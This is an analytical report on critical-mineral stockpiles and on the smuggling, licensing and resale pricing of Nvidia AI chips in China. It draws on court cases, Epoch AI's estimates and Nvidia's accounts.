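Japan has stored minor metals since 1983, after two oil crises exposed its dependence on imports. The target is 60 days of normal domestic consumption, or 30 days for some minerals. According to Asiatopro (2026), a Japanese website on rare earths, the government agency JOGMEC should hold 42 days' worth of the 60 and private companies the other 18. But companies have no legal duty to store minor metals, though they must hold 70 days' worth of oil.

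The reserve now covers 34 categories of minerals. All 17 rare earths form a single category, even though a factory that needs dysprosium cannot use surplus cerium instead. Until 2025 JOGMEC planned its purchases and releases separately, which slowed emergency releases. Under the new rules, the government sets overall policy and JOGMEC writes one plan for both purchases and releases, with the government's consent. The plan includes target days, quantities and timing.

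China's tighter controls on exports to Japan severely tested this reserve from January 2026. Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw materials in the first half of the year, down 82%, and 204 tonnes of yttrium, down 74%, according to Japanese customs figures in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026). If Japan had held exactly 60 days' supply of each and kept using them at the rate of the previous year's imports, its dysprosium would have run out after 73 days and its yttrium after 81, both in March, even with the reduced imports.

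Yet in October the Financial Times reported that Japan was still months from running out of yttrium, as Kern notes. Japan may have held more than its target, or factories may have used less. Its imports in early 2025 may also have included metal for storage, which would make normal use look higher than it was. The government doesn't publish its holdings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the supply in early 2026 came from the national reserve and how much from company warehouses.

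S&P Global reports that the United States entered the dispute with a strategic reserve of germanium but none of gallium. The government has since added another $2 billion to the National Defense Stockpile and started Project Vault to build a separate stockpile for economic security. Tom's Hardware compares the planned reserve to the US oil reserve created in 1975. The comparison is loose because oil buyers can refill a reserve from many exporting countries, while most of the supply of several of these minerals comes from the country whose restrictions the reserve is meant to guard against.

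A reserve can be cheap to run but hard to fill. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that a stockpile covering a year of exposed magnet rare-earth imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million. Suppose these countries import 100 tonnes of a metal a year and use all of it. If China allowed no extra exports, storing a year's supply within five years would mean taking 20 tonnes a year from their own factories. Governments would do better to fill reserves when supply is plentiful, or to buy from new mines outside China.

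### Did stockpiling raise prices?

Erbium, holmium and ytterbium come closest to showing the effect of fear alone on prices. China announced licensing for all three rare earths in October 2025, then suspended it until 10 November 2026. As that date approached, users rushed to stockpile erbium in case Beijing did not renew the suspension, and analysts and traders told Antena 3 that this had sharply raised its price. Argus's prices inside China also rose between early June and August 2026, by about a quarter for holmium and three-quarters for ytterbium. The suspended controls cannot have restricted supply, so buyers' expectations are a likely cause, though other demand may have contributed.

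Stockpiling by traders also helped raise gallium prices in 2023. Nobody has reliable figures for how much gallium is in private warehouses, so researchers cannot estimate how much the stockpiling raised prices or predict how far prices would fall if the owners sold.

Short suspensions of export bans can renew the rush to buy. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to the US by only two months. If a Chinese supplier applied for a licence on the day of the announcement and officials took all 45 working days, the decision would come at about the time the suspension ended. An American company that relies on ordinary licences therefore has good reason to order more than it needs whenever an approval comes through.

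## Court cases, market reports and estimates: diversion of AI chips and resale prices in China

Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips that enter China illegally, whereas researchers who study minerals can start from customs records. A server can be sold and exported openly to Malaysia or Singapore, then go untracked. The evidence therefore comes from prosecutions, journalists' interviews with Chinese traders, and estimates based on both.

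### The main cases

| Case | Goods and dates | Amount said to have reached China | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | $2.5 billion of servers ordered, 2024–25 | At least $510 million | Three charged, March 2026; one has pleaded guilty |
| Megaspeed | At least 136,000 Nvidia chips imported, 2023–25 | Disputed; about 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Criminal investigation; on the Entity List since November 2026 |
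| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million of servers, mainly 2023–24 | More than $300 million | Owner charged, October 2026 |
| Hao Global | $160.8 million of chips bought or sought, 2024–25 | About $50 million | Company and owner pleaded guilty, 2025 |
| Singapore fraud case | Servers bought in 2023 and 2024 | Unproven | Three charged, 2025 |
| Florida front company | 400 A100 chips, 2024–25, and two failed shipments | 400 chips | Four charged, November 2025 |
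| Thai buyers | Orders for 1,250 servers, from October 2023 | None; the orders failed | Three charged, March 2026 |

Supermicro, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors accuse one of its co-founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker of conspiring to send these servers to China without licences. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men had a company in South-East Asia order about $2.5 billion of servers and claim to be their end user.

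The $2.5 billion is the value of the orders, not of the servers that reached China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a value. They also allege that most of the servers the company ordered went to China, which would put the total between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

If they are right, about a fifth of two years' orders went to China within a few weeks. The AI Diffusion rule was due to cap chip sales to most of South-East Asia from 15 May 2025, so the group may have been trying to act before the cap took effect, as graphite buyers did before a deadline in 2023. Nvidia's newer B200 chips were becoming available that spring, which could explain the rush equally well.

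The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the co-founder pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November, while the manager remained a fugitive. It also reports that the servers went through a Thai company to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The guilty plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China.

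### Megaspeed

The case against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is nearly as large but much less certain. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises an October 2025 New York Times investigation, which found that Megaspeed had grown out of a Chinese gaming and cloud company, had committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips, and had allegedly re-exported them to China or let Chinese companies use them.

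Bloomberg reporters then compared Megaspeed's imports with what Nvidia had found at its data centres. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the American research group Epoch AI, quotes the figures. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, and Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 of them. The missing 50,000 could have gone to China, but some could also have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia had not visited.

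The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police in June, according to its joint statement with the Justice Department (Department of Justice, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. Eight days before the statement appeared, Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relayed a New York Times report that the Commerce inquiry had stalled. The two departments say instead that the Justice Department took over the lead.

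Commerce put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. They were the first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). For those 17 months, the only publicly known barrier was Nvidia's refusal to sell. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls.

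### Smaller cases

The Hao Global case has the firmest numbers because the owner of the Texas shell company pleaded guilty. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the US attorney called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case. The company bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of H100 and H200 chips, paid $53 million, and got about $50 million of chips to China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.

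If the $53 million and the $50 million cover the same goods, the company lost about 6% of the goods it had paid for. Enforcement stopped most of the orders, but largely before the company had paid for them. The company therefore lost future profits but very little capital, so the seizures alone would not have made the business unprofitable.

In the newest large American case, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that the owner and others used false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

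Singapore has charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore AI chip court case adjourned until August*. In November 2026 the Home Affairs Ministry said it was also investigating false declarations about Supermicro servers, and complained of limited cooperation from the company. Supermicro said it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

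The two remaining cases show why attempted and completed shipments should be counted separately. In Florida, four people allegedly used a fake property company to send 400 A100 chips to China. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that law enforcement disrupted two further shipments, including one of 50 H200s, but *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia) had described those 50 chips as successfully shipped. In the Thai case, the three defendants allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million and later another 500, but both deals failed.

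### Where end-use declarations failed

In several of these cases, no licensing officer read the buyer's declaration about the end user before the chips left. Malaysia and Singapore did not require licences for such purchases at the time, so the declaration went to the manufacturer, which would lose the sale if it rejected the declaration. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that people on the seller's side helped prepare the false records.

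Some of the declared buyers were also implausible. Hao Global had been inactive for a decade before it began ordering chips worth millions. Prosecutors say the South-East Asian company in the Supermicro case could neither store nor use the servers it bought. Comparing each order with the buyer's premises, power supply and past business might have raised doubts about both companies.

Supermicro's auditors and Commerce officials inspected the South-East Asian buyer only after its servers had allegedly gone to China, and the defendants allegedly deceived the inspectors.

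Declarations sometimes worked. According to Gerut, a company's compliance staff stopped one of the Thai orders. The November 2026 rule should also bring more declarations before officials, though MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* notes an exemption for companies with American headquarters or parents that meet reporting requirements.

### What the cases leave out

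Like the Chinese mineral cases, these cases show only detected diversion. Large operations may be easier to find than small ones because they leave more invoices and involve more people who might talk. American prosecutors are also more likely to discover schemes that involve American suppliers or banks. Other governments may catch some of the rest, as Taiwan did when it indicted nine people over the smuggling of servers with Nvidia's B300 chips.

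Cases also take years to reach court. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people in August 2025 over exports that had allegedly begun in October 2022. The Earthmade charges came about three years after the alleged scheme began. Few cases about conduct in 2026 have had time to reach court, so a low number of cases for that year would not show that smuggling had declined.

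The allegations could also overstate smuggling, because most are unproven and some chips that left their declared location may never have reached China. An estimate of total smuggling has to correct for investigators' mistakes as well as for the smuggling they missed.

### Counting diverted chips

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling into China, covering 2024 and 2025. It combines two estimates, one based on diversion cases and the other on the Chinese resale market. Both exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

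Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with a list of 12 cases from indictments and news reports. Epoch AI left out shipments known to have failed and converted the rest to H100-equivalents, for a total of about 282,000. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 of these and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together about 89% of the total. Prosecutors have not charged anyone in the Megaspeed case.

Epoch AI then gave the allegations less than full weight. It assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. It also assumed that reports are typically about 80% accurate.

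The last step adds undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and journalists have detected 25% of the total, so each detected chip stands for four. In simplified form:

Total diverted = alleged quantity × share accepted as real ÷ detection rate

Adding the midpoints of the Supermicro and Megaspeed ranges to the full amounts from the other cases gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying by 80% gives about 153,000, and dividing that by 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The two figures differ because Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each uncertain number from a range.

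Epoch AI bases its detection rate on comparisons with tax evasion, for which it cites a rate of 25%, and corporate fraud, at 33%. It argues that catching one smuggler often exposes earlier shipments, so chip smuggling should be detected more often than drug smuggling. This is reasonable, but chip smugglers operate across several countries and may be harder to trace than a company that cheats on its taxes at home.

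Investigators can detect a shipment long after the smuggler has sold it, so a 25% detection rate does not mean that smugglers lose a quarter of their chips.

### Counting resold chips

Epoch AI's second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and the next month the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

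Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers of smuggled chips operated in 2024, each generally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. If 75 sellers sold 2,000 chips each, that would be 150,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI's central assumption is that sellers handle 82% of the trade, which would bring the total to about 183,000 chips.

The evidence for 2025 is thinner because fewer reporters counted sellers. Epoch AI widened its range to between 20 and 200 sellers and allowed for much larger ones between April and July, when the United States blocked sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in those months, and that one reseller handled about $400 million.

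This method produces a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because the calculation multiplies two uncertain numbers. If there are twice as many sellers as expected and each sells three times as much, the total is six times as large.

### Combining the two counts

Epoch AI's combined estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's total.

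The combined median is closer to the resale figure, even though Epoch AI gave the diversion count more weight, because both ranges extend further above their medians than below them. If each method were equally likely to produce 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million, each would have a median of 500,000. Averaging every possible pair would give a median of 650,000, because five of the nine pairs include 1 million and average at least 650,000.

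Averaging also narrows the interval, which is appropriate if the two methods make unrelated errors. But the methods share some evidence. Five cases appear on both lists, and some of the $1 billion of chips in the Financial Times report may have been Supermicro servers that prosecutors also counted. The published interval is therefore probably too narrow.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate. The table shows the simplified formula's estimate and, in the last column, a weighted average of that estimate and the resale estimate of 700,000. Epoch AI does not state its exact weights, so the average here uses assumed weights of 60% for diversion and 40% for resale.

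| Detection rate | Diversion estimate, H100-equivalents | Combined with the resale estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million | 1.20 million |
| 25% | 610,000 | 650,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 | 430,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 390,000 |

Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate. The main text has a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a footnote has 10% to 60%. The central values are 25% and 24.5%, so the discrepancy hardly affects the median estimate of diverted chips. It affects the low end more, because a 60% detection rate implies about a third more diverted chips than an 80% rate.

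The list can grow as prosecutors announce new cases. They announced the alleged Earthmade shipments five months after Epoch AI published its estimate, although most of the shipments fall within the period it studied. In one order, 27 servers with H100s cost about $7.6 million. At that price, with eight chips per server, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. Some of the servers held weaker chips, so the case would add at most about 3% to the list.

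### Why three similar estimates are not three confirmations

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, had made earlier estimates. Epoch AI compares their medians with its own:

| Period | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
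| 2024 (CNAS) | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The totals are medians of the combined ranges, so they do not equal the sums of the yearly medians. The ranges are wide; CNAS's range for 2024 runs from 17,000 to 772,000 chips.

Epoch AI's estimate for the two years is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips and 47% higher in computing power. The gap in computing power is larger because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models. For 2025, it assumes a roughly even split between Nvidia's latest generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300, and the older H100 generation, while ChinaTalk assumed fewer Blackwells. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting both support a large Blackwell share.

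The estimates' similar results are weak evidence that any of them is right, because they share much of their method. ChinaTalk took CNAS's figure for 2024 and projected it forward. Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's method of multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller, and its range for the number of sellers in 2024. If the reporters who counted those sellers included many with no chips to sell, all three estimates would be too high. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases is the main independent evidence, and most of it comes from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases.

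### Resale prices and the break-even loss rate

The most widely quoted prices for Blackwell servers in China come from the Financial Times, which interviewed Chinese traders. In July 2025 it reported that servers with B200 chips sold there for about 50% more than in the United States. A year later it reported that the price of a DGX B300, an Nvidia server with eight Blackwell chips, had risen from 4 million yuan to more than 8 million ($1.1 million) in six months, according to *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*, OODA Loop's summary of the report. The server typically costs about $400,000 in the United States.

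The break-even loss rate is 1 minus the ratio of the source price to the destination price. The first row compares the resale price in a deal from Epoch AI's list with the manufacturer's approximate price.

| Goods | Price outside China | Price in China | Premium | Break-even loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 chips, 2024 | $50 million | $103 million | 106% | 51% |
| B200 server, July 2025 | 100 (index) | 150 (index) | 50% | 33% |
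| B300 server, start of 2026 | $400,000 | $550,000 | 38% | 27% |
| B300 server, mid-2026 | $400,000 | $1.1 million | 175% | 64% |

In July 2025, a smuggler of B200 servers could lose one shipment in three and still cover the cost of the goods. By mid-2026, a smuggler of B300 servers could lose nearly two in three. The rows cover different products, so only the two B300 figures show how the price of the same machine changed.

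If handling cost $50,000 a server and each seizure brought a fine of twice the server's American price, the seizure rate at which smuggling a B300 server broke even would have risen from 7% at the start of 2026 to 34% by the middle of the year. Enforcement that could have made smuggling unprofitable in January might therefore have been insufficient by July.

These prices are approximate. Traders have reasons to exaggerate, and a smuggler may pay more than the usual American price to obtain servers through a front company. The summary gives only one American price, so it does not show whether the server became more expensive in the United States during the same six months.

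### Tighter enforcement or stronger demand

The Financial Times attributed the increase to both an American crackdown and strong Chinese demand. As with minerals, data on quantities would help to separate the two effects, but Epoch AI's estimates stop at the end of 2025, and nobody has published comparable figures for 2026.

The timing fits tighter enforcement, since prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges in March 2026, in the middle of a period when the B300's price doubled. Epoch AI lists that network at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 21% of its combined estimate for 2024–25. If the network's closure had cut supply by 21% and nobody had replaced it, a demand elasticity of about 0.34 would have been enough to double prices. Demand could be that inelastic among companies that badly need computing power. However, the Supermicro inspections had begun in 2025, so the network may have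 stopped shipping before prices rose.

Prices of a smaller product point to demand as well. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation chip that Chinese start-ups use to run language models, cost about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 and up to 130,000 by the time of the report, an increase of up to 160%. The large prosecutions mostly concerned servers, so a crackdown on the networks involved should, by itself, have affected the workstation chip less. The crackdown could still have raised the chip's price if buyers who could no longer find servers bought the chip instead.

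Stronger demand alone cannot easily explain the increase. If smugglers could have brought in more servers at the same cost, competition among them would have kept the price near its old level. Instead, the gap between Chinese and American prices grew from about $150,000 to $700,000 a server, so additional servers must have become harder or riskier to obtain. Enforcement is the obvious explanation, but a worldwide shortage of B300s would have a similar effect.

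Both causes probably contributed, but the available prices are not enough to tell how much each did. Weekly prices from around the time of the March arrests would help, as would rental prices for the same chips outside China, where Chinese companies could still rent them in the first half of 2026. If rental prices had risen as steeply as resale prices, demand would be the better explanation.

### The American enforcement record

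Since January 2025, the Justice Department has charged 17 people in six investigations of alleged chip smuggling worth billions of dollars, according to its joint statement with Commerce. The statement also reports an 18-fold increase in Commerce's penalties compared with the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export-control cases, not just chips.

Gerut counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology sent to China in the 12 months to May 2026. More than four-fifths of this came from the Applied Materials and Cadence penalties, which were for technology other than AI chips and are a poor guide to the risk for someone who resells Nvidia servers through a shell company.

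Prison is the greater threat to such a person. Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Few defendants have been sentenced yet, and the Supermicro broker's sentencing is not due until September 2027, so traders have little basis for judging how severe the punishment will be.

Congress approved an extra $44 million for BIS to combat illegal technology exports, and the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the agency for the 2027 fiscal year. Gerut reports that the request would double the export-control workforce. The agency would still be small compared with the trade it polices. At the mid-2026 price gap of $700,000 a server, smuggling about 640 B300 servers would yield $450 million before costs, as much as the administration requested for BIS to enforce controls on all goods for a year.

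### Nvidia's changing account

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. That November an Nvidia spokesman told reporters that smuggling was "extremely difficult and risky" and that the company did not support or repair restricted products. After the Supermicro charges in March 2026, Nvidia called diversion "a losing proposition across the board", according to the Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026).

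Refusing to repair smuggled servers should make them less valuable, because buyers cannot replace failed parts under warranty, but it has not stopped them from being sold. In mid-2026, Chinese buyers were paying more than two and a half times the American price for servers that came without Nvidia's support.

Huang changed his position at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told senators, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He said that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell the finished machines to data centres and cloud companies, and that the smuggling happens further down that chain. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export law and never knowingly diverted chips.

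The dates in Jensen Huang's testimony are hard to reconcile with the earlier denials. He first suspected diversion "around 2025", according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*, but had learned of the Megaspeed investigation in 2024. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about smuggling when newspapers had already reported it.

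Huang said that Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed but had found no proof of smuggling. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the no-sale list after somebody blocked some inspections of shipments. Huang is not an independent witness on Megaspeed, since he acknowledged an affair with one of its executives that began in late 2024. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that he promised senators a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and tracking software.

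## Company accounts and licence records: stockpiling and licensed sales of chips

Nvidia reports its sales to shareholders every quarter, so outsiders know far more about the legal trade in AI chips than about smuggling. Its accounts also record the chips it could not sell when a government changed the rules.

### H20 sales before the licence requirement

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the October 2023 limits. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion of these chips between their introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the US government began requiring licences, according to Epoch AI. Together the chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's total processing performance, which implies roughly 1.5 million chips at about $12,000 each.

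The H20 was expensive for its computing power. Buyers paid about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $51,500 in one 2024 smuggling deal. Part of the difference is explained by the H20's faster memory, Nvidia's support and freedom from legal risk. But a performance limit can also raise the cost of computing without changing any listed price, because buyers get a weaker chip for their money.

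H20 sales were growing quickly when the licence requirement took effect. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter to 27 April 2025. That leaves about $13 billion for the earlier period, or a little over $3 billion a quarter if that period lasted a year. According to a summary of the earnings call by Alpha Spread, a financial data site, Nvidia had another $2.5 billion of H20s that it could not ship that quarter. Without the licence requirement, it would have sold about $7.1 billion, roughly twice the earlier rate.

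Ordinary growth in demand could explain most of the increase, since Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue was also 73% higher than a year before. Companies that feared a cut-off might also have ordered early.

Stockpiling is harder to identify for chips than for metals. A factory gradually uses up the gallium it hoards, so a researcher can estimate when the stock will run out. A cloud company can install extra H20 chips immediately and run them for years, and a researcher cannot tell from sales figures whether the company bought them earlier than it otherwise would have.

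### From write-down to licences

The US government told Nvidia about the H20 licence requirement on 9 April 2025. Unlike graphite buyers in 2023, Chinese H20 buyers had no time to order more before the requirement took effect, so Nvidia was left with surplus stock. It first disclosed a charge of $5.5 billion, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The final charge was $4.5 billion, for excess stock and purchases it had already committed to.

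Nvidia had expected to sell $8 billion of H20s in China in the next quarter, but Nvidia (2025) reported that August that it had sold none to customers based there. It sold about $650 million of them elsewhere, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the write-down. These sales suggest that a chip designed for one restricted market had some value in others, but they replaced less than a tenth of the lost revenue.

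Washington began issuing licences in July 2025, and a few Chinese customers received them, according to Fortune (2025). Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20. Nvidia's licensed H20 sales came to about $60 million, as Lianhe Zaobao's *英伟达披露过去一个季度向中国出售少量H200晶片* reports. That was less than 1% of what Nvidia had expected to sell in one quarter.

### Two governments' permission for the H200

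President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Chinese regulators then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they wanted and what they would use them for. The regulators were considering import caps and a requirement to buy Chinese chips as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. A sale would therefore need approval from both the US and Chinese governments, and buyers would have to explain their plans to each.

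Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to start shipping H200s by mid-February 2026 and to fill initial orders of 40,000 to 80,000 chips from existing stock, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). The US government's January rule allowed sales subject to the 50% ceiling, testing in the United States and checks on buyers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the government also imposed a 25% tariff and eventually approved ten Chinese buyers.

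In March 2026 Jensen Huang announced that the US and Chinese governments had cleared shipments and that Nvidia was restarting production to fill Chinese orders. The company had not yet recorded any H200 revenue from China. By late July it had taken a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200 stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia (2026) explained in its quarterly filing that the Chinese government had restricted sales and that it had shipped only a fraction of the quantity its US licences allowed.

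The shipments Nvidia made accounted for less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, or under $890 million. Sales increased after Beijing cleared ByteDance and Tencent to receive about 10,000 H200s each. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia did not disclose the H200's share.

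Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped these shipments, but did not explain why. Nvidia (2026) forecast no revenue from data-centre computing products in China for the following quarter.

### The chips in Hong Kong

About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting permission to enter mainland China, two people told Reuters (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). The H200 and H100 have the same total processing performance, so the stored chips had almost as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled total.

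Beijing had let several large internet companies import about 10,000 H200s each. If all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would be 100,000. Nvidia's licensed sales from late April to October were at most about $3.3 billion, so the average price would be no more than $33,000 a chip, which is plausible for an H200.

The 600,000 figure is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, that many chips would be worth $12 billion, so Nvidia cannot have already recorded most of them as licensed sales. Nvidia or its suppliers might still have owned them, intermediaries might have bought them elsewhere, or Reuters' sources might have overstated the number. If Nvidia owned them, they would have cost about $3 billion to make, based on its usual profit margin, which is far more than its $0.4 billion charge.

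Unlike stockpiles built by fearful buyers, this one formed because the importing government was keeping the chips out. The Information had reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, so many of the chips in Hong Kong could become outdated before anyone uses them. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's newest models.

Three people told Reuters that small quantities did reach the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Some of these shipments may have evaded Chinese import limits on their way to companies that Washington had approved, and others may have gone to barred users. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reports that procurement records indicate a university with close military ties bought H200s in October, although it was on the Entity List. Those chips could have been either licensed or smuggled.

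### Who paid the 25% charge

The US government collects the 25% charge as an import tariff, though news reports often describe it as a share of Nvidia's sales revenue. The chips are made in Taiwan and incur the tariff when they enter the United States for testing, before going on to China. If their declared import value equalled their sale price, $2.4 billion of sales would have produced $600 million in tariffs.

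Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers and did not expect to. Simple theory predicts that a single seller with constant production costs and a straight-line demand curve would pass on half of such a charge.

Nvidia could afford to absorb a 25% tariff. At its gross margin of 75%, a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make, so the tariff would reduce the gross profit from $75 to $50. Selling chips it had already written off would be even more attractive. Beijing's limits also gave Nvidia little reason to raise prices, since it was already struggling to sell the quantity it had licences for.

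Most of the gain from the scarcity of H200s seems to have gone to the licensed Chinese buyers, while Nvidia paid the US government's share from its profits. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, or over $110,000 a chip. That figure includes the rest of the server, but it is still more than three times the licensed price estimated above. This is uncertain because Nvidia does not publish its H200 prices, and it made its statement about the tariff only a month into its largest quarter of licensed sales.

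### Resale demand at each turn

| Period | Licensed or unrestricted sales to China | Resale market in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 9 April 2025 | Almost $18 billion of H20s | Dozens of sellers offered stronger, restricted chips |
| April to July 2025 | No H20 sales after the requirement | More than $1 billion of restricted chips sold |
| Late July to December 2025 | About $60 million of H20s | Demand seemed to fall at first; later demand is unclear |
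| January to July 2026 | Under $0.9 billion of H200s | Price of a B300 server doubled |
| Late July to October 2026 | $2.4 billion of Hopper products | Price of an H200 server reached about three times its level a year earlier |
| November 2026 | Nvidia announced the end of Hopper shipments | Traders began stockpiling restricted chips |

Demand for smuggled chips seemed to weaken in July 2025, as soon as the US government agreed to license H20 sales. Hardly any H20s arrived afterwards, so buyers were probably responding to the prospect of legal supply. It is unclear whether they returned to smugglers when the Chinese government blocked the sales.

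Resale prices rose in autumn 2026 even though licensed deliveries were at their highest since the H20 licence requirement. The prediction that licensed supply lowers resale prices could still be right. If about 100,000 H200s arrived, they may have met only a small part of demand, and prices might have risen further without them.

### Did middle-tier countries buy early?

Washington announced the AI Diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported, and exporters were due to comply from 15 May. Buyers in countries facing a cap had four months to order early. If many did, sales to them should have risen before the deadline and fallen afterwards.

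Nvidia's accounts allow a rough test for stockpiling. Customers with headquarters outside the United States provided 35% of its revenue in the six months to 27 July 2025 and 30% in the last three of those months. This implies that they provided about 40%, or $17.8 billion, in the quarter to 27 April. The apparent fall after April looks like the end of a rush to buy chips.

Excluding the H20 removes most of the fall. Subtracting $4.6 billion of H20 sales reduces the earlier figure to $13.2 billion, compared with $13.4–14.0 billion in the next quarter, depending on where the buyers of the remaining H20s had their headquarters. Rounding in the published percentages could change the earlier figure by about $0.7 billion, but these numbers show no sign of a large rush.

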